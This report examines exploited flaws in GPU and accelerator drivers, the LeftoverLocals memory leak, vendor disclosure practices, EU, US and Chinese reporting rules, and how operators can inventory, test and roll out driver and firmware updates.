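Attackers have also used the driver for another Qualcomm accelerator, the digital signal processor, which handles audio, images and some AI work. While investigating phone surveillance in Serbia, Amnesty International gave Google crash logs from an attack. The logs did not contain the exploit, but Google Project Zero examined the driver code they pointed to and found six flaws, including CVE-2024-43047, which Qualcomm said attackers were probably using.

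### GPU flaws in CISA's catalogue

CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities when three conditions hold: it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and there is a clear remedy such as an update. The GPU driver flaws that it added between 2021 and mid-2025 were mostly in phone chips. They included these:

| Added | Driver | Flaws | Who reported the exploitation |
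|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Mali | CVE-2021-28663, CVE-2021-28664 | Google, in an Android bulletin |
| March 2023 | Mali | CVE-2022-22706, CVE-2022-38181 | Google's Threat Analysis Group |
| October 2023 | Mali | CVE-2023-4211 | Arm |
| December 2023 | Adreno | CVE-2023-33106, CVE-2023-33107 | Qualcomm, citing Google |
| June 2024 | Mali | CVE-2024-4610 | Arm |
| June 2025 | Adreno | CVE-2025-21479, CVE-2025-21480, CVE-2025-27038 | Qualcomm, citing Google |

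Google, which develops Android, supplied much of this evidence. It employs people to hunt for attacks on Android and can compare their findings across many phones. No outside group can see attacks on GPU servers as well, because each provider holds its own logs and few have a reason to publish them. This difference in visibility, as well as attackers' preferences, could explain why there are many phone entries and few server entries.

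CISA can also add flaws to its catalogue late. Arm fixed CVE-2022-22706 in January 2022, but CISA listed it 14 months later, the day after Google described the attack in the Emirates. The flaws behind the NHN Cloud breach can't be listed until someone identifies them by CVE number. An operator who updates only what CISA lists would therefore not be prompted to update the driver, even though the victim has publicly blamed it for the breach.

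CISA's separate notes on individual CVE records can't replace the catalogue, because they may be out of date. GCVE's record for CVE-2025-23284, a flaw in NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, changed in February 2026, but CISA's exploitation entry of "none" still dated from August 2025.

### How much incident reports can prove

A laboratory exploit shows that an attack is possible, but a break-in also shows that someone thought the driver worth attacking and got an exploit to work on machines they had not set up. Quarkslab demonstrated its exploit on a laptop, while NHN Cloud's attackers, if the company's account is right, got theirs to work on a production system.

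The evidence for that account is thin. Articles in at least five languages describe the breach, but nearly all their facts come from NHN Cloud's notices, often through one report by the news site BleepingComputer. Nexo Causal and ThreatRoundup both summarise that report, so neither independently confirms the account. In the phone cases, by contrast, Google's researchers had captured exploits or could match crash logs to particular code.

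NHN Cloud also has a reason to favor this explanation, since customers may forgive a flaw in NVIDIA's software more readily than a lost administrator password. But a false account would be risky, because the company reported the breach to KISA and faces compensation claims. The driver explanation is more likely right than wrong, but it is an early finding by the victim's own staff and could change as the investigation continues. A CVE number, a sample of the exploit or a technical report from KISA would make it much stronger.

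Late detection also limits the evidence. NHN Cloud confirmed the breach six days after the earliest attempt in its logs, and in early December it was still working out when the attackers got in. Intruders may have erased the traces of other attempts. The known cases therefore give only a minimum count, and cannot be used to calculate how often attackers use this route.

### Stolen credentials and shared hosts

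Most attackers who want to get into AI infrastructure probably have easier options than a driver exploit. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers first got in with stolen or guessed credentials in 22% of breaches and by exploiting software flaws in 20%. The security company Mandiant found a wider gap in the cloud breaches it investigated in 2024. Where it could identify the way in, phishing accounted for 39% and stolen credentials for 35%. Neither company counts GPU driver exploits separately, and they could be only a small part of the software flaw category.

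Exposed software has also let attackers reach GPUs without any driver flaw. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described ShadowRay, a campaign against servers running Ray, a program that spreads AI workloads across many machines. Ray's developers expected it to run only on trusted networks, so it accepted jobs without a password. Some operators had left it open to the internet, which let the attackers submit their own jobs. They used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and collected passwords and access keys. A stolen key immediately lets an intruder pose as a legitimate user, while a driver exploit takes weeks of expert work and may crash the machine.

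These figures measure how often attackers use each route, but give little indication of the damage. Suppose a server runs containers for eight customers. A stolen customer key normally exposes that customer's data, while taking control of the host through a driver flaw exposes the data of all eight. If each customer's data is equally valuable, the driver route does as much expected damage even if it succeeds one-eighth as often. An attacker who then reaches the provider's management tools can do far more damage. Giving each customer a virtual machine with a whole GPU reduces this risk.

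The driver argument is weaker if the stolen credentials belong to one of the provider's administrators, since these may give access to every host in a region without an exploit. The provider has to guard against both driver exploits and stolen credentials, and NHN Cloud's revocation of leaked privileges suggests that its attackers may have used both.

A customer can protect its own keys, require a second login factor and keep its services off the public internet, but it can't update the driver on a host it shares with other customers, and it usually can't see which version is installed. ThreatRoundup advises customers to ask about the driver's patch level, and KBY Technologies suggests asking in writing how the provider separates tenants from the driver and how quickly it installs fixes.

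## How reports of flaws reach the people who run the hardware

A cloud customer depends on several companies to fix a flaw in a GPU driver. Whoever finds the flaw reports it to the vendor, which writes a fix. If the GPU is a licensed design from Arm or Imagination, the fix then has to pass through the chip maker and the device maker. NVIDIA and AMD publish drivers directly, but a cloud provider still has to test and install them.

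| Who | What they usually learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The full report, often with a demonstration program | When the finder sends it |
| Other vendors with the same flaw | The full report | During the embargo, if someone thinks to ask them |
| Chip licensees and server makers | The fix, sometimes with little explanation | When the vendor releases it, or earlier by private agreement |
| Large cloud providers | Sometimes the flaw and a fix | Before the bulletin, by private agreement |
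| Other operators | The bulletin | On publication |
| Cloud customers | Whatever the provider tells them | Often never |

These dates can be months apart even when only one vendor is involved, as with Quarkslab's report to NVIDIA. LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024, involved seven GPU vendors.

### LeftoverLocals

Each compute unit in a GPU, a block of arithmetic circuits, has a small, fast scratch space called local memory, where programs copy data they need repeatedly. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how GPUs from several makers left this data in place when a program finished. The next program could read it, even if that program belonged to another user. GPU page tables did not prevent this because they protect the GPU's main memory, not local memory.

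The attacker needed only permission to run GPU programs, and the code that copied the leftover data could be shorter than ten lines. The GPU kept no record of these reads, so a victim had almost no way to detect the theft.

Trail of Bits, a security company, tested the attack on a seven-billion-parameter language model. The model ran in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program, on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each. The attacker recovered about 5.5 MB each time the attack program ran, which added up to about 181 MB for each question the victim asked the model.

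This was far less than the whole model, so the researchers worked in two stages:

1. They collected about 80 MB of weights as the model's 33 layers ran. That was enough to recognise an openly available model, which an attacker could then download in full.
2. They watched for the last layer, which multiplies a large table of weights by a list of numbers only about 4 KB long. The list fitted into local memory, so they could copy all of it and repeat the multiplication with the downloaded weights.

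The result was the model's next word or part of a word. By repeating the second stage, the researchers could follow the model's answer as the victim received it, though their copy had a few repeated, missing or wrong words. To simplify the demonstration, they had replaced llama.cpp's code for this multiplication with a version that used local memory in a more typical way. They thought an attack on the original code was possible but would need more complicated mathematics.

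The leak worked between containers on a shared Linux server. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were probably safe, because they tend to give each customer a whole GPU or divide it in hardware, but it could not find enough documentation to be sure.

#### Four months of coordination

Trail of Bits reported the flaw on 8 September 2023 to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure when a flaw affects many vendors. CERT/CC began contacting the vendors three days later and proposed to publish on 11 December. On 22 September the report also went to the Khronos Group, the industry body behind the OpenCL and Vulkan programming interfaces. Google, Microsoft and other software companies joined the process later. In November, vendors asked for more time, and Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024.

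| Vendor | Response | Position on 16 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Acknowledged the report on 14 September | Devices still vulnerable; AMD was considering remedies |
| Qualcomm | Acknowledged it on 15 September | New firmware fixed some devices |
| Apple | Replied on 13 January | A17 and M3 chips fixed; an M2 laptop still leaked in a test six days earlier |
| Imagination | Released a fix to its licensees in December | Some GPUs affected, according to Google |
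| NVIDIA | Replied on 29 September | Not affected |
| Arm | Replied, on a date Trail of Bits does not give | Not affected |
| Intel | No reply | No leak on the hardware that Trail of Bits tested |

AMD was the first vendor to reply but still had no fix four months later, so a quick acknowledgement is a poor guide to how soon a fix will come. The five-week extension helped some users, because Google scheduled ChromeOS updates with protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs to ship on the day the flaw became public.

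The information spread unevenly, as Imagination's case shows. Its licensees had a fix in December, but Trail of Bits had seen no leak on the Imagination GPU it tested, and learned that other Imagination GPUs were affected only when Google told it two days before publication. The description in CERT/CC's public note lists AMD, Apple and Qualcomm but not Imagination, so someone with an Imagination GPU could have read it and concluded that there was nothing to install.

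Users without a fix could change their own GPU programs to overwrite local memory before finishing. Few could do this in practice, since AI programs do most of their GPU work through libraries that other people wrote. Clearing the memory through the driver could also fail. The open-source Mesa driver for AMD GPUs used a separate GPU program to clear it, and an attacker's program could run after the victim's program finished but before the clearing began.

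NVIDIA may have avoided the flaw because academics had already published research on similar leaks in its GPUs. If so, NVIDIA's customers benefited from that research.

### The Mali patch gap

Some vendors had no fix for LeftoverLocals. In 2022, Arm fixed flaws in its Mali GPU driver within weeks, but phone makers did not pass the fixes on.

Beer (2022), of Google Project Zero, described five flaws that a colleague, Jann Horn, found in the driver in three weeks. Three let a program keep using memory pages after the driver had returned them to the system. If the kernel reused such a page as a page table, an ordinary app could take control of the phone.

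Project Zero reported the flaws in June and July. Arm fixed them in July and August, listed them on its public page of driver vulnerabilities and published the corrected source code. Project Zero waited another 30 days, then released its technical details between late August and mid-September. When it checked its Mali test devices in November, every one was still vulnerable. No phone maker's bulletin listed CVE-2022-36449, the number Arm had assigned. The affected brands included Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google's own Pixel.

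Attackers could therefore study Arm's corrected code for about three months while phone owners had no update to install. Beer had also heard from several sources that exploit sellers already had some of the same flaws. The spyware attack Google discovered that November used another Mali flaw that phone makers had been slow to fix.

Arm's fixes were public, so the phone makers could have closed this gap without early notice if they had someone watching Arm's page and a quick way to test and ship new drivers. Server owners can face the same delay when a fix passes through another manufacturer, as it did with AMI's management software.

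### Project Zero's early announcements

Project Zero normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits 30 more days for users to install the fix before it publishes the details. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero also publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw.

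Willis's main aim was to shorten what he calls the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier having a fix and its customers adding it to their products. A phone maker that sees a GPU supplier's name on the list can ask about the fix and reserve time to test it. The public can also see how long each vendor takes.

Google Project Zero's tracker for 2026 and its list for 2025 include several graphics and video accelerators:

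| Product | Reports | Days to a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination PowerVR GPUs | Four, from February to May 2026 | 84, 84, 87 and 101 |
| Samsung Xclipse phone GPUs | Two, in July 2026 | 89 and 94 |
| BigWave, a video decoder in Google's Pixel phones | Three, in June 2025 | 199, 199 and 201 |
| AMD Radeon | One, on 9 October 2026 | Not fixed by 3 November; deadline 7 January 2027 |

Most of the fixes arrived close to the 90-day deadline, which suggests the deadline influences when vendors finish them. But the sample is tiny, and Google missed its own team's deadline for BigWave by more than three months.

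The tracker also lists the first user device known to have received each fix, but this entry reads "Unknown" for all six PowerVR and Xclipse reports. It may be that device makers had not passed on the fixes, as in 2022. Or nobody may have checked, since most of Apple's entries also read "Unknown" even though Apple updates its own phones. So far, the trial has produced good data on how fast suppliers write fixes, but very little on the delay that Willis wanted to reduce.

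An operator with AMD GPUs can do only a little with the October entry, because it does not specify whether the flaw is in the Windows driver, the Linux driver or the firmware, or whether AMD's Instinct data-centre accelerators share the faulty code. The operator could ask AMD and set aside time for an update in early January.

### The dispute over early notice

Vendors usually want to keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, and they choose which partners to tell before then. Under its guidelines, Intel generally publishes a flaw only once mitigations are available. NVIDIA's policy is to notify customers when it has a fix or workaround, through a bulletin or by contacting particular customers. AMD also follows coordinated disclosure and gives some customers details of fixes through its representatives. These statements would allow private notice to cloud providers, but an operator cannot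 learn from them who receives it, how far in advance, or how to qualify.

Researchers who find a flaw sometimes tell large cloud providers directly, as the Toronto researchers did with GPUBreach. A smaller GPU cloud would have had to wait for publication to learn about it.

Vendors mainly argue that a secret is more likely to leak as more people learn it. If each company on a list has an independent 1% chance of leaking a flaw before the fix is ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten companies and about 63% with 100. A vendor can also protect more people by telling a provider with a million customers than by telling one with a thousand.

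Smaller operators answer that their customers then face the same attackers for longer. The standard example of this problem became Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let programs on most modern processors read data they should not have been able to reach. Large cloud providers learned of the flaws in 2017 and prepared updates. Many smaller hosting companies found out with the public in January 2018 and had to share information with each other while their larger competitors were telling customers they were protected. Project Zero, one of the finders, had let its own deadline lapse and disclosed the flaws only after 216 days.

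Under its disclosure policy, Project Zero now normally refuses to give affected third parties early, private access to its reports, and it asks vendors not to share them unnecessarily (Google Project Zero, 2019). It had seen such arrangements cause leaks, delay fixes and involve inconsistent rules about whom to include. Its public announcements instead give everyone the same limited information.

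The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the trial's added pressure on vendors but worried that announcements with no indication of severity would cause needless alarm. He also pointed out that Google benefits when its team damages confidence in competitors' products. The tracker's data partly counter this second objection, since five of the six reports past their deadline on 3 November 2026 concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products.

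In response to the concern about attackers, Willis said that an announcement contains no technical details, so it alerts people without showing anyone how to attack. That seems right for a product as large as a GPU driver, where attackers already assume that flaws exist. The argument would be less convincing for a small component with only a few functions, because the product's name alone would narrow the search.

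There is little public evidence on how often embargoes leak. The LeftoverLocals embargo covered at least nine companies and lasted four months, apparently without a leak. This counts against the strictest version of the vendors' argument, but only weakly, because it is a single case and companies have little reason to publicise leaks.

The case for secrecy is much weaker once a fix is public, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Notifying only some operators then mostly keeps the information from those who lack the staff to make that comparison. AMD's 17-month silence about its MI300 flaw is therefore hard to defend.

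A vendor that does give early notice could at least publish its rules. The Xen Project, which develops an open-source hypervisor, publishes the list of organisations that receive its advance warnings and the conditions for joining, which small hosting companies can meet. An accelerator vendor could do the same and require members to keep the details secret. The list would be longer, so the details would be somewhat more likely to leak, but operators would know whether they were on it.

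### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some flaws in "products with digital elements", a category that includes most hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties already cover products put on the market before that date, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains.

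Two kinds of event trigger a report. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as a break-in that could let attackers put malicious code into it. A flaw that only researchers have exploited does not require a report, so GPUBreach and LeftoverLocals would not have required one on the evidence available when they became public.

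| Report | Deadline | Main contents for an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The manufacturer, the product and, if known, the EU countries where it is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what the manufacturer and users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Severity, impact, details of the remedy and anything known about the attacker |

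For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a manufacturer does not have to include a CVE number in its early warning. This lets the manufacturer report before identifying exactly which flaw the attackers used.

#### Who receives a report

The manufacturer files each report once, on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a government-appointed group that handles cyberattacks. For a company based in the EU, this is normally the team in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. For a company without a main establishment in the EU, it is the team in the country where its authorised representative is based or, failing that, where its main importer, its main distributor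 or most of its users are.

The first CSIRT then passes the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. It can delay this in exceptional cases, for example while a finder and a vendor are still working under an embargo. In even rarer cases, ENISA receives only an outline at first.

In 2023, dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft of the law in an open letter, warning that government agencies would hold a collection of unfixed flaws that spies or criminals might steal. The concern is reasonable, because if a vendor learned of an attack on 1 March and released a fix on 1 May, several agencies could know about the unfixed flaw for almost two months. The provisions for delay reduce this risk but also reduce the number of defenders who hear early. The later notification is more sensitive than the 24-hour report, which contains very little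 that an attacker could use.

#### When users hear

After the manufacturer learns of an exploited flaw or severe incident, it must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. It must tell them about any steps they can take to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but if the manufacturer fails to inform users in good time, a CSIRT may do so.

An operator therefore cannot expect a warning within 24 hours. A GPU vendor may not know who its users are, because many bought their cards inside another company's servers. It will probably publish a bulletin, and operators already watch for those. ENISA adds an exploited flaw to the EU's public vulnerability database only after a remedy exists and the manufacturer agrees.

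#### Chips, drivers and rented accelerators

The Act covers components that companies sell separately, so a GPU and a downloadable driver both appear to count as products. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's guidance says that a company that builds another company's component into its own product must report an exploited flaw in that component only if attackers have exploited it in the company's own product. Otherwise, the company must still deal with the flaw, and must tell the component's maker unless the maker already knows.

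From December 2027, manufacturers will have to handle flaws in their products' components effectively throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. A phone maker that left Arm's fixes unused for months, as several did in 2022, could then be breaking the law. The reporting duty continues after support ends. NVIDIA plans to stop updating its Volta cards after 2028, but if attackers exploited a flaw in those cards in 2030, NVIDIA would still have to report it.

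Accelerators that customers can only rent seem to fall outside the Act, because the Commission's guidance excludes software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses. A customer who rents a TPU or a Trainium chip does not obtain the chip or its firmware, so Google or Amazon would have no duty under the Act to report an exploited flaw in it. The Act does cover remote processing that a manufacturer designs and that its product needs in order to work, as TechInformed explains, so a phone assistant that depended on the phone maker's own accelerators might qualify. A TPU sold to a customer and delivered to its data centre in the EU would also seem to be covered, like any other hardware product. The separate NIS2 Directive requires European cloud providers to report significant incidents, but those reports describe the provider's service and may not identify the flaw.

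#### The NHN Cloud case and first results

The NHN Cloud breach became public less than three months after the reporting duty began. A vulnerability can count as exploited even if the attack happened outside Europe, and NVIDIA sells the same drivers in Europe. If NVIDIA had reliable evidence of which flaws the attackers used, it would probably have had to send an early warning within 24 hours. If it had learned of the exploitation before 11 September, it would not have had to report it. NHN Cloud's notice gave no CVE numbers, so NVIDIA could argue that it did not yet know of a particular exploited flaw. Outsiders cannot check whether NVIDIA filed a report, because the platform does not publish reports.

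The main weakness of the trigger is that a manufacturer has to report only exploitation it knows about. The duty will probably produce few reports about GPU servers, where attacks are hard to detect.

It is too early to measure the results. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live by mid-September. ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028. ENISA also advises companies to register only when they have something to report, so registration numbers will be a poor measure of how well prepared companies are.

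### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general law that makes manufacturers report exploited flaws to the government. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws sets deadlines for federal agencies to install fixes, but places no duty on vendors. A 2023 rule requires listed companies to disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, and a 2022 law directs CISA to collect incident reports from operators of critical infrastructure. Both concern the victims of attacks, so a vendor that knows its driver has an exploited flaw might not have to report it.

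China's rules, in force since September 2021, go further than the EU's. A company must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it and no fix exists. Microsoft argued in 2022 that this requirement had probably helped Chinese state hackers learn of flaws before they were fixed. The rules also generally forbid researchers from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A researcher in China who discovered LeftoverLocals could have reported it to AMD, Apple and Qualcomm one by one, but could not legally have sent it to CERT/CC.

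## How an organisation can get notice and install updates in time

Operators have to find out which of their machines have a flaw and install the fix, and many are slow to do so. From April to July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters at 25 companies that rent out GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that one provider's shared cluster ran software more than two years out of date, including the program that manages NVIDIA's drivers across the cluster. At several providers, the testers escaped from containers through CVE-2025-23266, a Container Toolkit flaw that NVIDIA had fixed in July 2025. Azure has a Gold rating from SemiAnalysis, yet its NVIDIA driver was older than the firm's minimum version.

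These are snapshots, so they don't show how many days a typical provider takes to install a driver, and providers don't seem to publish such figures. But the providers had lent these machines to a reviewer and had good reason to make sure they were well maintained, so ordinary customers probably get nothing better.

### What to put in the inventory

An operator can act on a bulletin only if it knows what it runs, down to the version. The inventory has to cover more than drivers, and the fixes come from different companies:

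| Component | What to record | Who usually supplies the fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel driver | Card family, branch and exact version | The GPU vendor or the Linux distribution |
| vGPU software | Version of the manager on the host and of the driver in each guest | NVIDIA |
| Container toolkit | Version, and whether optional features are on | The GPU vendor |
| Firmware stored on the GPU board | Board model and version | The server maker, sometimes the GPU vendor |
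| BMC and any separate GPU controller | Board model and version | The server maker |
| Network cards with their own processors | Firmware and operating system versions | The card's vendor or the server maker |
| Embedded accelerators | Board model and system version | The vendor or the device maker |

A branch is a series of driver releases that the vendor maintains together. In May 2026 the fix for CVE-2026-24187 came in three Linux driver versions, one per branch. The vGPU software was numbered separately, and AhnLab's notice gives the fixed versions of the Virtual GPU Manager as 20.1, 19.5 and 16.14. The notice also lists driver 580.159.03 as both affected and fixed, so a tool that copied its list of affected versions would keep flagging machines that already had the update. Taking version numbers from the vendor is safer.

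Organisations can easily overlook network cards. Nanos and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's BlueField cards have their own Arm processor, memory, Linux system and BMC. Many GPU clouds rely on these cards to keep customers' traffic apart. Embedded accelerators also have separate bulletins. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) describes one from 24 November that anyone watching only the GPU driver bulletins would have missed. It covers ten flaws, one of them scored 9.8, in the software for NVIDIA's Jetson and IGX boards, which companies build into robots and industrial equipment.

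The inventory should also show who uses each machine, because the version number alone doesn't distinguish a server that runs strangers' containers from a workstation with one user. The server needs the update first.

### Notices that software can read

NVIDIA advises customers to subscribe to its emails, which announce new bulletins and major revisions. Subscribing is free and takes a few minutes. An operator also needs notices from its server makers, its Linux distribution and any other chip vendor it buys from. National agencies repeat the more important notices. For example, ADGM carried an alert from the UAE's Cyber Security Council about NVIDIA's May flaws. Some news will come from researchers instead. Schock mentions two flaws in NVIDIA's open kernel modules, NvRoot and ForgePtr, that researchers made public in November 2026, between two of NVIDIA's driver bulletins.

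Reading all of this by hand is slow, so vendors have begun to publish bulletins in a fixed structure, the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF). Each CSAF file identifies the publisher, the dates, related notices, and the products and versions covered. It also lists the flaws and links each one to the versions that have it, the versions that fix it and any workaround. A program can download each new file, compare it with the inventory and open a repair ticket for every machine that matches.

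NVIDIA began publishing an initial set of bulletins in this format on GitHub on 1 October 2025 and planned to add more product lines. An operator should check that the files cover all its hardware before it stops reading the emails. Matching the files to an inventory can also fail if the two use different names for the same product.

A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement has a narrower scope. In it, the vendor reports whether a particular flaw affects a particular product, using one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A vendor that reports "not affected" has to explain why, for instance because the product lacks the faulty component or an attacker cannot reach the faulty code. Vendors can publish VEX statements inside CSAF files or separately.

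A "not affected" statement for GeForce cards would have settled the question that NVIDIA's December bulletin left open. Server makers would have even more use for VEX because their products contain so much firmware from other companies. After Eclypsium disclosed the MegaRAC flaw, each maker could have listed its affected models weeks before it had a fix. A VEX statement is still only the vendor's opinion, and the vendor can be wrong about what an attacker can reach.

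#### Private notice before the bulletin

Nanos and colleagues recommend that GPU clouds join NVIDIA's embargo programme, through which members hear of flaws before the public and can prepare updates. They also report that Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, considers it a waste of time to keep flaws found with AI on a private list, because other people with the same AI model will find them too. This is a good argument for short embargoes but a weaker one against joining, because members can prepare during an embargo while everyone else has to wait.

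### Choosing a driver branch

The Linux distribution Ubuntu passes NVIDIA's drivers on to its users, and its *NVIDIA GPU Driver Updates* reports about two new drivers a month. An organisation that tests every driver before installing it would therefore have to test about 24 a year. It can cut that to about four by staying on one driver branch.

NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* describes three kinds of branch for data-centre GPUs. A new feature branch is for users trying new functions and has no set support period. A production branch gets fixes every quarter for a year. A long-term support branch lasts three years, but NVIDIA promises fixes only "on a reasonable effort basis", and the document's comparison table lists quarterly releases for only one year.

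| Branch (Linux) | Type | First release | End of security updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term support | June 2023 | June 2026 |
| R580 | Long-term support | August 2025 | June or August 2028 |
| R595 | Production | March 2026 | March 2027 |
| R610 | New feature | August 2026 | August 2026 or August 2027 |
| R620 | Long-term support | November 2026 | November 2029 |

The release dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software loses support. Where the table gives two end dates, the earlier is from NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* and the later is from the website. For R610, an operator who relied on the website would expect a year of fixes that NVIDIA does not promise. NVIDIA also publishes its release information in a machine-readable file, so an inventory tool can warn operators when a branch is about to lose support.

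For most servers in December 2026, R580 looks like the sensible choice. It has had more than a year of fixes, including one in October, and has at least 18 months of support left, while R595 has less than four. R620 will be supported longest, but it only came out on 4 November, so it makes more sense for new machines than for urgent upgrades of old ones. Owners of Volta cards such as the V100 need R580 in any case. The security-only driver that TweakTown reported in October, 582.78, belongs to the Windows side of that branch.

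The last release of NVIDIA's R535 driver branch, on 28 April 2026, fixed the flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in May. Support had ended by the time NVIDIA disclosed another 114 flaws in September, and endoflife.date still listed no newer R535 driver in mid-November. Operators still on R535 had to switch branches under time pressure. They could have switched in spring at their own pace, since newer drivers generally run programs written for older versions of CUDA.

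### Testing, draining and installing

Operators should read the known issues in a new driver's release notes, then test the driver on at least one machine of every hardware type, using the jobs those machines normally run. They should compare speed and error counts with the old driver. They should also keep the old package in case the new one causes trouble, though going back to it brings back any flaw the update fixed.

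Linux cannot unload a kernel module while a program is using it, so the operator has to clear running jobs off a machine before updating its driver. A scheduler such as Slurm can "drain" the machine by letting current jobs finish and sending no new ones. Training jobs that run for weeks usually save their progress at intervals, so the operator can stop one just after a save and resume it on another machine.

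A training job can span thousands of machines and stop if one drops out, so a large operator cannot simply restart servers whenever they need an update. Meta (2024) described a method it calls maintenance trains, in which it takes a small group of servers out of service, installs every pending update, and puts them back before moving on to the next group. Larger groups interrupt jobs less often, but Meta must keep more capacity in reserve. Machines in one cluster may briefly run different low-level software, but the CUDA library stays the same throughout a job. The trains stop automatically if failures or maintenance use up the reserve, and Meta can send an emergency train for urgent fixes.

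Meta was updating more than 50 components this way and had built its own software to coordinate the work. An operator with 50 servers can follow the same principle without such software by updating one machine, then a few, then the rest at a steady rate, and deciding beforehand how many failures will stop the process.

The last step is to confirm which driver each machine is running. Schock warns that the December fix takes effect only after a restart or a reload of the kernel module. Until then, the package database shows the new version while the kernel still runs the old one, so a scanner that reads only the database will wrongly report the machine as fixed. On Linux, the file /proc/driver/nvidia/version shows the version of the loaded driver, and NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool reports both that and the GPU's VBIOS version. Machines that were off or busy when the others got the update are the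 most likely to fail this check.

### Why firmware arrives later

Firmware often reaches the operator through the server maker, which has to adapt it first. For example, the maker has to make AMI's MegaRAC BMC software work with a particular board's fans, sensors and power supplies. The maker then tests it with its other firmware and signs it with its own key. The board rejects firmware without that signature, so the operator cannot install AMI's version directly. After the MegaRAC disclosure, these steps left some customers without a fix for about five weeks.

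Makers also repackage GPU drivers. GCVE's copy of a CSAF file from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) links to an NVIDIA bulletin of 24 July 2025, a Dell notice of 25 July and a Lenovo notice of 13 August. The wait can be much longer. Cybersecurity Help's *Lenovo update for NVIDIA GPU display driver* (2025) appeared on 29 December and includes CVE-2025-23309, which NVIDIA had disclosed in October. An operator can usually avoid the delay by downloading drivers from NVIDIA, but the server maker may then decline to support a combination it has not tested.

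Some GPU firmware updates also come directly from NVIDIA. A September 2025 bulletin, listed by Vulners, directed owners of HGX and DGX systems to NVIDIA's own download page for a VBIOS update. One server may depend on several update sources, so the inventory should record the source for each component.

Firmware updates normally require a restart, so it makes sense to install them while the machine is already cleared of jobs for a driver update. But if the firmware fix isn't ready, the driver update shouldn't wait for it.

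### How much each delay costs

Suppose an operator has 500 machines with a flawed driver, and NVIDIA publishes its bulletin 21 days after releasing the fixed driver, as it did in May 2026. The operator begins testing when the bulletin appears, tests for five days and then updates 25 machines a day, including weekends. A machine counts as exposed from the release of the fixed driver until the end of the day it is updated.

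All 500 machines wait 26 days before the first update, which makes 13,000 machine-days. Updating them all takes another 20 days. The first machines wait one of those days and the last wait all 20, so the average is 10.5 days, which adds 5,250 machine-days. The total is 18,250 machine-days.

| Change | Exposure in machine-days | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,250 | |
| Start testing when the driver comes out | 7,750 | 10,500 |
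| Update 50 machines a day instead of 25 | 15,750 | 2,500 |
| Skip testing | 15,750 | 2,500 |
| Start testing early and update 50 a day | 5,250 | 13,000 |

Starting early saves more than four times as much as doubling the rate of updates. An organisation can do this without private notice by treating every new driver on its chosen branch as a security update. The drawback is that some releases may turn out to contain nothing urgent. Skipping the tests saves no more than doubling the rate does, and risks putting a bad driver on 500 machines.

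The 21 days applied to Linux servers as well as to Windows. The fixed R595 driver for Linux is dated 28 April (NVIDIA, 2026), as is the fixed R580 driver (NVIDIA, 2026). The interval varies. The fixed R595 driver for December's flaw, 595.112.13, was newer than any that endoflife.date listed in mid-November, so it probably came out no more than three weeks before the bulletin and perhaps on the same day. Starting early has no benefit when the driver and bulletin appear together. Waiting 20 days for a server maker to repackage the driver, as with Lenovo in July 2025, would add 10,000 machine-days.

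The calculation assumes that every update works and that every machine is equally at risk from the first day. It leaves out the time before a fix existed, when some attackers may already have known of the flaw. The total also doesn't show the benefit of updating the machines most at risk first. If 100 of the 500 machines run strangers' containers and the operator starts testing early, updating those 100 first cuts their exposure from about 1,550 machine-days to 750, but the total for the fleet stays at 7,750.

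### Before a fix exists

An operator that knows of a flaw but cannot yet install a fix can still reduce the risk. Each measure has drawbacks, and those with smaller drawbacks give less protection.

| Measure | What it helps against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep customers who don't trust each other off the same kernel | Takeover of one customer's work by another through the driver | More GPUs, often several times as many for small jobs |
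| Restrict access to the GPU's device files | Attacks from programs and accounts that don't need the GPU | Staff time, and some broken monitoring tools |
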